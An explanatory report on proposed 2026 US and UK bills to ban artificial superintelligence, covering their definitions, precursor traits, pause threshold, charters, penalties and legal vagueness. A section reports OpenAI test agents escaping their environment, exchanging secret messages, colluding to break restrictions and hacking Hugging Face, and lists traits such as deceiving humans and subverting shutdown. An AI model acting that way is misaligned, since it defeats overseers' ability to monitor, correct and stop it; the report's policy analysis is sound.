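# Legislative proposals to ban artificial superintelligence: what they would prohibit, who would be exempt and how they might favour established firms

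## What a ban on superintelligence is and who has proposed one

A ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) would forbid people and companies from building or running AI that far exceeds human ability across most domains. Nobody has yet built such a system by the usual definition, so drafters have to describe it in advance. Legislators proposed two such bans in September 2026. In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Neither looks likely to become law soon. Both target the handful of companies that train the most capable models, and people disagree about whether a ban would hurt those companies or protect them from rivals.

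### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a neural network, which uses a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets the parameters in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the developer's computers run the network on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network predicts each next token, and the computers measure the error and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. In the second stage, the model attempts tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing a piece of software, and a grader scores the attempts. Training then strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Many of the resulting models work as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, step by step.

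Developers don't program a model's abilities by hand. They can forecast roughly how good a model will be, but they learn what it can do mostly by testing it after training. This is a problem for any law that sets its limit by what a model can do, because a company may not know that a training run has exceeded the limit until the run is over.

Compute, the computing power that goes into training or running a model, is easier to count in advance. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six FLOP per parameter per token, if the model uses all its parameters on every token. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would take about five weeks. Few firms can buy or rent that many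 chips, which is largely why there are so few frontier developers.

### Human-level AI, superintelligence and self-improvement

*The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the leading companies' goal as AI "general enough to do anything a human can do". Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI. MIRI is a nonprofit that has long warned against this goal.

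Superintelligence lies somewhere above that, but definitions differ on how far. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes it as AI "vastly more capable than humans". Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, sets a lower threshold in *The AI Ban We Need* (2025), requiring only that the AI outperform humans across all cognitive tasks. A system slightly better than people at everything would meet Miotti's definition but not Bloomberg Law's. The American bill's threshold is lower still. Its sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which sounds a lot like human-level AI. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful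 enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, the first part of the bill's definition may already cover a product on sale.

Recursive self-improvement is AI repeatedly designing and building better AI with little human direction. A system could in principle reach superintelligence without it. The worry is that a model as good as the people who develop models could help build a successor that is better at the job, and so on, perhaps faster than anyone can check the results. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body for advanced AI, raised this in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham at the end of November 2026. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) printed the passages that Burnham read aloud to MPs. The institute wrote that companies already use AI to build their next models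 and that there is evidence that this speeds up development. It called the question of how far the process goes "highly uncertain". Supporters of a ban tend to want the law to cover precursors as well, meaning the abilities, resources or lines of research that could lead to superintelligence, since a law that waits for the finished system may come too late.

### Four things that people call a ban

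A permanent ban has no end date. The American bill from Sanders and Casar would impose one on developing or deploying superintelligence. A pause stops work until a date or an event, and the same bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. A conditional ban stays in force until a stated test is met. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that is not lifted before there is public support and scientific consensus on safety. A licence is official permission to do something otherwise forbidden. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, developers of advanced systems would need federal approval before deploying them.

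The categories overlap. A pause that ends when an agency finishes its rules lasts as long as the agency takes to write them. A conditional ban with a test that nobody can pass is in effect permanent, while a "permanent" ban lasts only until a later legislature repeals it. Licensing differs from the other categories in its effect on competition, because it allows some firms to sell a product that others may not, whereas a ban on everybody leaves no firm with the product.

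### The case for a ban

Campaigners had made the argument for years before a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, brought it to a wide public with its October 2025 statement. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. More than 1,000 experts and public figures signed, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists. The signatories expected companies to try within the coming decade to build systems that outperform people at nearly every cognitive task, and they feared economic upheaval, lost civil liberties, loss of human control and possibly extinction.

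Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists an unusual political mix of supporters, including the conservative commentators Bannon and Glenn Beck, the former national security official Susan Rice, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The list is good evidence of the proposal's political reach but rather weak evidence about the technology. Transformer also reported that 30% of the American public, a large minority, think superhuman AI should never be developed.

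In a TIME essay, Miotti argued that governments should forbid superintelligence before it exists, because afterwards there may be nobody in a position to correct the mistake. According to Miotti, no one knows how to control AI vastly more competent than any human, yet companies are spending billions to build it as fast as possible. Many experts expect it within about five years, and leading scientists warn that it could cause human extinction. TIME illustrated the essay with satellite images of the ozone hole, as an example of a global threat that countries ended by acting together. The comparison is a bit generous, since scientists could measure the ozone hole but nobody can yet measure a superintelligence. In a second TIME essay, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Miotti (2026) urged governments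 not to wait for "another warning shot".

MIRI's researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. The AI Security Institute is more cautious, and probably more persuasive to a government. In the passages that Byrne printed, it stresses how unsure it is, but believes that AI, on its present path, may advance faster than people's ability to supervise it. The case for a ban depends on that concern, so someone who thinks methods of control will keep up has little reason to want one.

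Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, applied this argument to the UK, which it said should first prohibit superintelligence at home, then build a coalition of states that agree to prohibit it everywhere. The reasoning works if governments share the premise that nobody can control the technology. A government that believes its own companies can control it will see it as valuable and have every reason to let others give it up first.

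### The case against

Critics most often complain that the bill is too broad. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that if AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, as the sponsors say, then the bill outlaws today's AI because of what some later system might do. In August Sanders had written to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google asking for a pause. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, replied for the Cato Institute, another libertarian body, that Sanders was mixing up separate problems and proposing the wrong remedy for them.

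Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, raised a sharper objection to the October 2025 statement, according to Marketing AI Institute. He asked how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it. If nobody can, the only way to meet the statement's condition is to authorise some official body to build it. The ban would then hand the technology to a consortium of governments, which already have armies and police. This is a real problem for a conditional ban. A permanent ban avoids it but gives up whatever good a controllable superintelligence might do, even if researchers later learn how to control it.

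A national ban's other weakness is that it binds only one country. American and Chinese companies lead the field, and the White House is wary of any measure that could make American firms lose ground to Asian rivals, as Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported from the UN in September. To address this, both bills include a duty to seek an international agreement, but neither delays the national ban until one is reached.

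Someone can accept the danger and still think that a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far, and that a pause and a competent regulator would be enough. The American bill also includes a pause and a regulator, so this objection applies only to its ban.

### How a break-in became the main exhibit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Forkast described the incident as the primary evidence for the American bill. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office gave it more space than any other example in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, without naming Hugging Face. The office said that more than 1,000 agents found their own way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break OpenAI's restrictions, and that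 the company took nearly two weeks to notice. It quoted some of the messages, including "We should obey collective".

The sponsors probably chose the OpenAI incident because earlier arguments for a ban relied on what a future system might do, while here a company had actually lost track of its own software for days. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems.

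The episode is strong evidence against relying on OpenAI's methods of containment and monitoring. They failed with models well short of superintelligence, and it is hard to see why they would do better against stronger ones. The episode is weaker evidence for a permanent ban, because a failure of containment is also an argument for better containment, outside inspection or a pause. It supports a permanent ban only if one also assumes that no amount of such work will ever be enough.

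### The American bill's prospects

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September and introduced it on the 23rd. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Besides the ban and the pause, the bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its penalties would include prison terms and corporate dissolution.

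Some employees of AI companies backed it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, who was speaking personally, thought existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Their support does not establish their employers' positions.

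The same story described the bill as unlikely to pass. Republicans controlled Congress and had struggled to agree even on much milder AI rules, and President Donald Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. The sponsors seem to have been looking beyond this Congress. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reported that progressives saw the ban as a priority for would-be Democratic presidential candidates as well as for Congress, and Sanders said that candidates "have got to start talking about it now". The bill was still a proposal when Reason attacked it in late November. It also has little time left, because it will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to start again.

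### The British bill and the government's alternative

The British campaign built up over a longer period in Parliament. In December 2025 Narayan (2025), answering a written question for the government in *Artificial Intelligence*, said that there was much uncertainty about superintelligence but that ministers had to take the possibility seriously. In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked in the Lords what plans ministers had for an international moratorium, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

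Sobel presented the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to make the case for a new law. Sobel told the Commons that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to ask Burnham to back the bill and to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to pursue an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Sobel also wrote of a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians, but these had endorsed binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which commits them to less than a ban.

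On the day Sobel presented the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it. Ministers did not think it the "right approach", though they were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Without government support, the bill is very unlikely to become law. As Pinsent Masons explained in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, private members' bills very rarely pass because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

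Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. It probably did not happen. On 19 November the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead a Commons debate on restricting "runaway machine intelligence", and Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called it the first debate in the chamber on regulating advanced AI systems. It could hardly have been the first if MPs had debated Sobel's bill six days earlier. (The press is not a perfect guide here: Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had announced a debate led by Lake for 26 October.)

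On 23 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to a Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". His letter did not mention a ban (Narayan, 2026). On 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) promised to strengthen government cyber defences, create a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, and consider whether a pending cybersecurity bill could better protect essential services.

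Prime Minister Burnham's tone changed more than the policy did. On 30 November he told MPs that public bodies and companies had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. He also set out four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI for good. Britain will take these to the G20 as a proposed Manchester Compact, which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

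The compact concerns how developers behave and, unlike Sobel's bill, does not explicitly prohibit them from building superintelligence. But its first principle, that humans must always keep control, would already rule out a superintelligence if ControlAI is right that nobody can control one. Burnham has not drawn that conclusion. In December, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, by Business Quarter, reported that the prime minister wanted international principles to come before any dedicated British AI bill, which leaves Sobel's bill without the government time it would need to pass.

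## The American bill: what its text forbids and permits

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, 119th Congress) on 23 September 2026. Many of the early arguments about it were based on a one-page summary that the sponsors had published three weeks before. The bill defines superintelligence more narrowly than the summary did, sets a numerical limit for the pause, and creates a system of federal charters that the summary did not mention. It also bans "precursor" traits, which probably covers a good deal more than the ban on superintelligence itself.

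### Two tests for superintelligence

Under the bill, a system counts as superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. A system also counts if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The earlier summary by Sanders and Casar also covered systems that only match human performance. The introduced version requires a system to exceed human ability, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), so an AI that is only as good as people no longer meets the definition. Even if Brockman was right that Astra might count as AGI, that alone would not bring the model under this part of the ban.

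The comparison with people is still hard to apply. There is no agreed list of human tasks, so nobody can say when a system has passed half of them. The answer also depends on which humans the system is compared with, and the press accounts of the bill don't mention a comparison group. A model can do better than the average adult at law exams, translation and chess but worse than specialists in all three. The summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities, which would have mattered a lot for open-weight models because anyone can download and retrain them. Stan's account of the introduced definition doesn't include a similar phrase.

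The disempowerment test doesn't compare a system with people, so one that was mediocre at most things but brilliant at designing pathogens could meet it. In the summary, this test included "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", and the introduced version adds the destruction of humanity. A developer can't test for these outcomes directly, so the evidence would have to come from smaller tests of hacking, deception and weapons design, which the bill restricts separately.

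### The precursor traits

The bill also names six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Reason, the term means any trait of a system that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call named three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The remaining trait is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office gave on 3 September as an example of the "dangerous abilities" the sponsors meant to ban.

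The bill almost certainly bans any system with one of these traits, though accounts of it differ. Casar told reporters that it bans systems that display the traits, and Reason read the text the same way, adding that a single trait is enough. Stan, however, described self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which suggests that inspectors would monitor such systems.

In the one-page summary, the new agency was to "supervise the removal" of dangerous capabilities, so a company whose model turned out to be good at hacking would have had to remove that ability under supervision. Under the introduced bill, having the model is already an offence. The press accounts don't mention a minimum size, so a small model with one of the traits would be as illegal as a large one.

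### Develop, possess, fund, deploy

The summary described a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. The introduced bill also forbids possessing or funding systems with a precursor trait, as Reason reported. It covers deployment inside the developer's own company as well as release to the public.

Internal deployment is probably the most important of these additions. AI companies use their strongest models for their own research well before they sell them. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, so a law covering only products on the market would not have applied to them.

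The ban on possession covers anyone who holds a copy of the model's parameters, which could include a cloud provider, a university or a hobbyist who downloaded an open-weight model last year. The developer of an open-weight model can stop distributing it but can't recall the copies people already have. The ban on funding presumably targets investors, but it might also cover a foundation that pays for a university's AI research.

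According to Stan, the ban on superintelligence itself covers only building and deploying it. Even if the drafters left possession out of that ban, the gap would hardly matter, because any superintelligence would almost certainly have at least one precursor trait.

### What the pause covers and what ends it

The pause would start at once and apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a figure that Stan took from the sponsors' section-by-section summary. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches that number after about 17 trillion tokens:

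6 × 10¹¹ × 1.67 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵

That is large but well below the frontier. Training the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes 12 times as much computation, and the 100,000 chips that would train it in five weeks would pass 10²⁵ operations in about three days. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 10²⁵ operations take about seven million chip-hours. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, a run of that size costs around $14 million, which a well-funded startup could afford.

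Because of its threshold, the introduced bill would leave most AI work alone. This contradicts a widely read post, which Marcus (2026) reproduced in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on the day of the announcement, claiming that "All AI development in the United States will be paused." Casar also said the bill would leave most AI work alone, and expressed excitement about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring.

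Since the pause applies to development, companies could presumably keep selling existing chatbots under this part of the bill. Whether they could maintain them is less clear, because developers often fix a safety fault by training the model a little more, and a cautious lawyer might call that development.

In early September MeriTalk described the pause as lasting until Congress established safety rules. According to Stan, the bill as introduced would instead lift it once the new department had a full staff and clear rules in place, so Congress wouldn't need to vote again. The press accounts give no deadline, and both conditions are open to interpretation, since government departments always have vacancies and people may disagree about whether rules are clear. Meeting the conditions could also take years. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a much smaller body that Congress created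 in July 2010, took a year to open and three years to get a Senate-confirmed director.

A president who dislikes regulation would normally leave a new regulator understaffed, but under these conditions an empty department would keep the pause in force. Companies that want to resume work would therefore have strong reason to lobby for the department to be set up quickly and funded well. They would also have reason to lobby for lax rules, since the pause would end however strict the rules were.

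### The department and its charters

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would police the industry. An expert board would advise it. According to the one-page summary, the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban the technology. The summary also proposed export controls.

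Once the pause ended, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, as Stan reported. This is arguably the largest permanent change in the bill. Most American companies get their charters from a state, often Delaware, which asks almost nothing about what they plan to do. A federal charter would work more like a national bank's. The Comptroller of the Currency, a Treasury official, decides whether a national bank may open, examines it afterwards and can shut it down if it fails.

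The government would judge a company before granting it a charter, but the company would still need approval to release a model. Roll Call reported that the department's rules would require firms to submit plans before development and to get final approval before public deployment.

The charter requirement covers selling as well as building, so a cloud company that only resells another firm's advanced model might need a charter. The accounts of the bill don't say what an applicant would have to prove or how long the department could take to decide. These details would largely determine whether a new firm could enter the market, and the department would probably settle many of them by regulation.

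### Prison and dissolution

People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, though Cappelletti noted that this maximum applies only "in some cases". Companies would face dissolution by the government, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Federal courts can already order the dissolution of a criminal enterprise under the racketeering laws. But if one of the world's most valuable companies were dissolved, its staff, chips and know-how would still exist and could go to a rival.

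Sanders and Casar compared the bill's prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is fair on the number of years, since federal law sets a maximum of 20 years for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme. But that crime requires the person to act willfully or knowingly, whereas the AI bill, according to Reason, also punishes recklessness. A nuclear weapon is also easier to recognise than an AI system that could lead to superintelligence.

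### Exemptions, and who could lawfully operate

The sponsors' summary and announcement and the press accounts of the introduced bill mention no exemptions. This is good evidence that the bill has no broad ones, because sponsors accused of overreach would normally publicize them. It is weaker evidence about narrow technical exceptions, which can be easy to miss in a definition.

Military and intelligence work is the most important case. *Reason* described the precursor ban as applying to any "person", and in American law that word usually excludes the government. The Supreme Court relied on this presumption in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), when it held that a federal agency was not a "person" that could use a procedure for challenging patents. Unless the bill defines the word more broadly, the Pentagon or the National Security Agency could arguably build what the bill forbids everyone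 else to build, although their contractors are certainly persons. The one-page summary had used the broader phrase "person or entity", which would make a government exemption harder to argue for.

No research exemption appears in the published accounts either, so the bill could catch some safety researchers. They sometimes deliberately train a model to deceive in order to test methods of detecting deception. If deceiving humans is a forbidden trait and developing or possessing a model with that trait is a crime, this work would be illegal without special permission.

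Narrow systems mostly fall outside the definition of superintelligence because they don't outperform people in most domains, but they can still have a forbidden trait. A tool that designs proteins for vaccines may also help someone design a toxin, which would give it the weapons trait no matter how little compute went into it. This fits poorly with Casar's enthusiasm for medical breakthroughs.

The accounts mention no exemption for existing models. Under the Constitution, Congress cannot punish people for training a model before the law existed, but it can make keeping the model afterwards a crime. Small firms get no special treatment. They benefit only if their models stay below 10²⁵ operations and have none of the traits.

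A charter does not seem to protect its holder from the bans either. Reason mentions policymakers at chartered companies when it discusses the criminal penalties, which suggests that they could be prosecuted too. On that reading, the bill would leave private companies with the following choices.

| System | During the pause | After the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence by either test | Nobody may build or deploy it | Nobody may build or deploy it |
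| Any system with a precursor trait | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy it | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy it |
| Other systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | Development stops | A chartered company may build them after submitting a plan, and release them after approval |
| Other systems below 10²⁵ operations | Anyone may build them | Anyone may build them |

The charter system may have almost nothing to regulate. If nearly every model above 10²⁵ operations can deceive people or speed up AI research, a charter is permission to build something that hardly anyone knows how to build. The sponsors can't have wanted a cabinet department for that, so they presumably expect the department to read the traits narrowly, or to let companies remove a trait under supervision before anyone prosecutes. The summary's language about removal suggests the second. But a ban on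 possession leaves no obvious room for a repair period, so the drafters would need to write one in.

### The objections in Reason

Reason's general objection, that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, is weak by itself. Federal law already makes it a crime to possess smallpox virus without authorisation, or a machine gun made since 1986, whether or not anybody has come to harm. When the possible harm is very large, waiting for it makes little sense. The magazine's more specific objections are better.

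The bill uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, which is strange given how much Casar talks about it. The omission probably has little legal effect, because the ban doesn't depend on the phrase. The relevant trait is automating or greatly accelerating AI research, and its wording is more of a problem. The bill doesn't put a number on "greatly". Reason thinks "automate" is clear enough without one, but the word could mean automating the whole research process or only some of its steps. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI did 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic already meets the definition if automating a quarter of the work is enough, but is at least several months away if the law means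 all of it.

The sponsors' press release makes the narrow reading of the bill harder to defend. It says that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Reason pointed out that the sponsors were describing today's frontier models as illegal. A prosecutor would quote the press release, though it isn't law and a judge could ignore it.

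Reason also objects that a single trait is enough to trigger the ban, and Casar's own description confirms this. The rule is easier to defend for weapons design and hacking, which are dangerous on their own, than for deception and self-modification, which are not always dangerous. A law that required two traits would permit a model that helps people build biological weapons, as long as it had none of the other traits. But a poker program deceives humans when it bluffs, and nobody considers it a threat. The law's reach therefore depends on whether "could lead to superintelligence" is a condition that a prosecutor must prove each time or just a label for the six traits. If it is a condition, the poker program would be legal, and the law would be narrower but much harder to apply.

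The remaining objection is that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In most American criminal law, acting recklessly means knowing about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and going ahead anyway. Recklessness is enough for manslaughter in many states, so the standard is not unusual. There is good reason to use it here, because a law that punished only those who knew they had a forbidden system would reward companies for not testing their models.

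A recklessness standard also creates a new problem. Frontier developers publish long assessments of the risk that their next model will help with weapons or automate research. These documents would be strong evidence that a company knew the risk and trained the model anyway, so companies that disclosed risks would be easier to convict than those that stayed silent. The drafters could fix this by protecting firms that test and report in good faith, or by requiring knowledge for prison terms and punishing recklessness only with fines. Reason is right that the bill has a flaw, but the flaw is in the penalties and doesn't justify dropping the ban.

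### Would the bill give fair notice?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away anyone's liberty without due process of law, and the Supreme Court has long read this to require criminal laws to give fair notice of what they forbid. In *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926) the court held that a law is invalid if people of common intelligence have to guess at its meaning. Lawyers call such a law void for vagueness. Later decisions also stressed the danger that a vague law lets police and prosecutors choose whom to charge.

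*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is probably the most useful precedent. The court struck down part of a sentencing law that gave longer terms to people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate how risky it was, and they kept disagreeing. But the court saw no problem with laws under which a jury weighs the degree of risk in what a defendant actually did.

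On that distinction, "greatly accelerate" would probably survive. It is a matter of degree, but a jury could apply it to a real model and hear evidence about how much faster the company's research went. "Could lead to" superintelligence is much weaker, because applying it means imagining a chain of future inventions that ends in something nobody has built. If the six traits are a complete list, a court could read the phrase as explaining why they were included and enforce the list. If they are only examples, the phrase determines what else is criminal, and even memory or arithmetic could lead to superintelligence. The clause would then be at serious risk of being struck down.

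In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that it tolerates more vagueness in rules for businesses, because they can take legal advice and ask a regulator what a rule means. This supports the bill, since AI companies have lawyers and the department could publish guidance. But the court is stricter when the penalty is criminal, and the pause starts before there is a department to ask. Requiring proof that the defendant knew what they were doing can also make a law less vague, though requiring only recklessness helps less. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the court required proof that the owner of an unregistered automatic rifle knew about the features that made it illegal. Congress can choose a lower standard if it does so expressly, as the AI bill apparently would.

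Even a successful challenge might not invalidate the law, because courts prefer to narrow a vague statute if they can. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited a loosely worded fraud offence to bribes and kickbacks rather than striking it down. A court could likewise limit the research trait to systems that carry out the whole process without people.

The complaint that the bill is vague also conflicts somewhat with the complaint that it obviously covers today's AI. A defendant whose conduct clearly falls within a law generally can't challenge it on the grounds that it would be unclear for somebody else. If frontier models plainly automate AI research, as the sponsors say and Reason accepts, then the leading companies have enough notice that the bill covers them. The vagueness argument would be more useful to a firm whose conduct is less clearly covered, such as one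 whose coding tool makes researchers a bit faster.

### The sponsors' replies

The sponsors had answered some of the broader criticism before Reason's article appeared. Casar rejected calls for companies to police themselves, saying that voluntary commitments based on a firm's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". Casar also acknowledged that some critics, including people in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to pursue one. That offers little reassurance, because the day before the bill came out, the president attacked a "globalist scheme to control" AI at the UN and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, as Roll Call reported.

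Sen. Bernie Sanders's office argued that the bill only holds companies to what they have already promised. OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" if its technology went beyond its ability to operate safely, and Meta had said it would "stop development". Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay deployment if its models outran its safeguards. These statements make it awkward for the companies to call a pause absurd. They give less support to the ban, because each promise depended on the state of the company's safeguards and allowed work to resume once they were good enough, while the precursor ban has no such condition.

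Some sympathetic critics disagree with the sponsors over roughly that difference. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who told the Senate in 2023 that the US needed an AI agency, could accept a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting years, but opposed a permanent and unilateral ban. Marcus was responding to the September announcement. The introduced bill sets a higher threshold for superintelligence, which addresses part of the concern, but the ban is still permanent and the precursor traits widen it again. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but also wanted something "more measured".

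### Casar's skinny bill

In a podcast interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement (RSI), and suggested that it might even win Republican votes, Reason reported. Casar had posted "Ban RSI" on 6 November. The day before, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had published an estimate that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development.

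The skinny bill would differ from S. 5493 in substance as well as length. Casar wanted the restriction to last "until we have better control on the situation", which makes it a conditional ban. The bill would presumably drop the general definition of superintelligence and the traits about weapons, hacking and deception, and perhaps the department and its charters too. Without charters, no official would decide which companies may build advanced AI.

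Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed a temporary ban before Casar did. In late September he announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would carry criminal penalties, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) described the ban as one part of a comprehensive package, so Khanna's bill is broader than Casar's idea.

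When the interviewer asked how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work, Casar pointed back to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which never defines recursive self-improvement. A short bill that copied only the Act's trait about automating or greatly accelerating AI research could outlaw most of the leading companies' products, because that may be the trait today's frontier models are most likely to have.

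A better definition would probably target what companies do. It could, for example, forbid developers to let AI design and train a successor unless people review and approve each step. A model that was capable of such work would stay legal, which would answer Reason's complaint about punishing potential. Congress would still have to decide how much review is enough, because a person who approves 400 steps a day is not supervising the work. It would also have to say who decides when the situation is under better control, since otherwise the temporary ban could not end.

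## The British bill: what its text forbids and permits

The fullest public text of the British bill is a draft from May 2026, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped to write it, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI published the draft the day before Sobel presented the bill, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). An MP can present a bill under the Ten Minute Rule with little more than a title, and Parliament often prints the text only shortly before second reading, if at all. An official version could differ from the May draft, but probably not by much, because the definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quoted in September matches the draft's except that one word is singular, and the purpose that Stan quoted also matches.

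The Hansard Society (2022) describes Ten Minute Rule bills as essentially policy aims in legislative language. Sobel's bill is more ambitious, with 42 sections, an inspection regime and life sentences, but it is unfinished. Some cross-references point to the wrong subsection, and the draft doesn't properly define "material improvement", a phrase on which the main offence depends. A court's reading of that phrase would largely determine whether the ban favoured firms that are already ahead.

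### A definition by effect

The British draft defines superintelligence only by what a system could do to the state, whereas the American bill mostly compares AI with people. Under section 3, an AI system is a superintelligence if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

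The draft's test is whether a system could seriously damage the country's security. This avoids having to decide which human tasks to count, but it covers different systems than a comparison with human abilities would. The draft might not cover a system that surpassed every mathematician and novelist but was useless at hacking and strategy, while it would cover one that was mediocre at most things but could take over military networks. The American bill has a similar test but requires the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, a considerably higher threshold.

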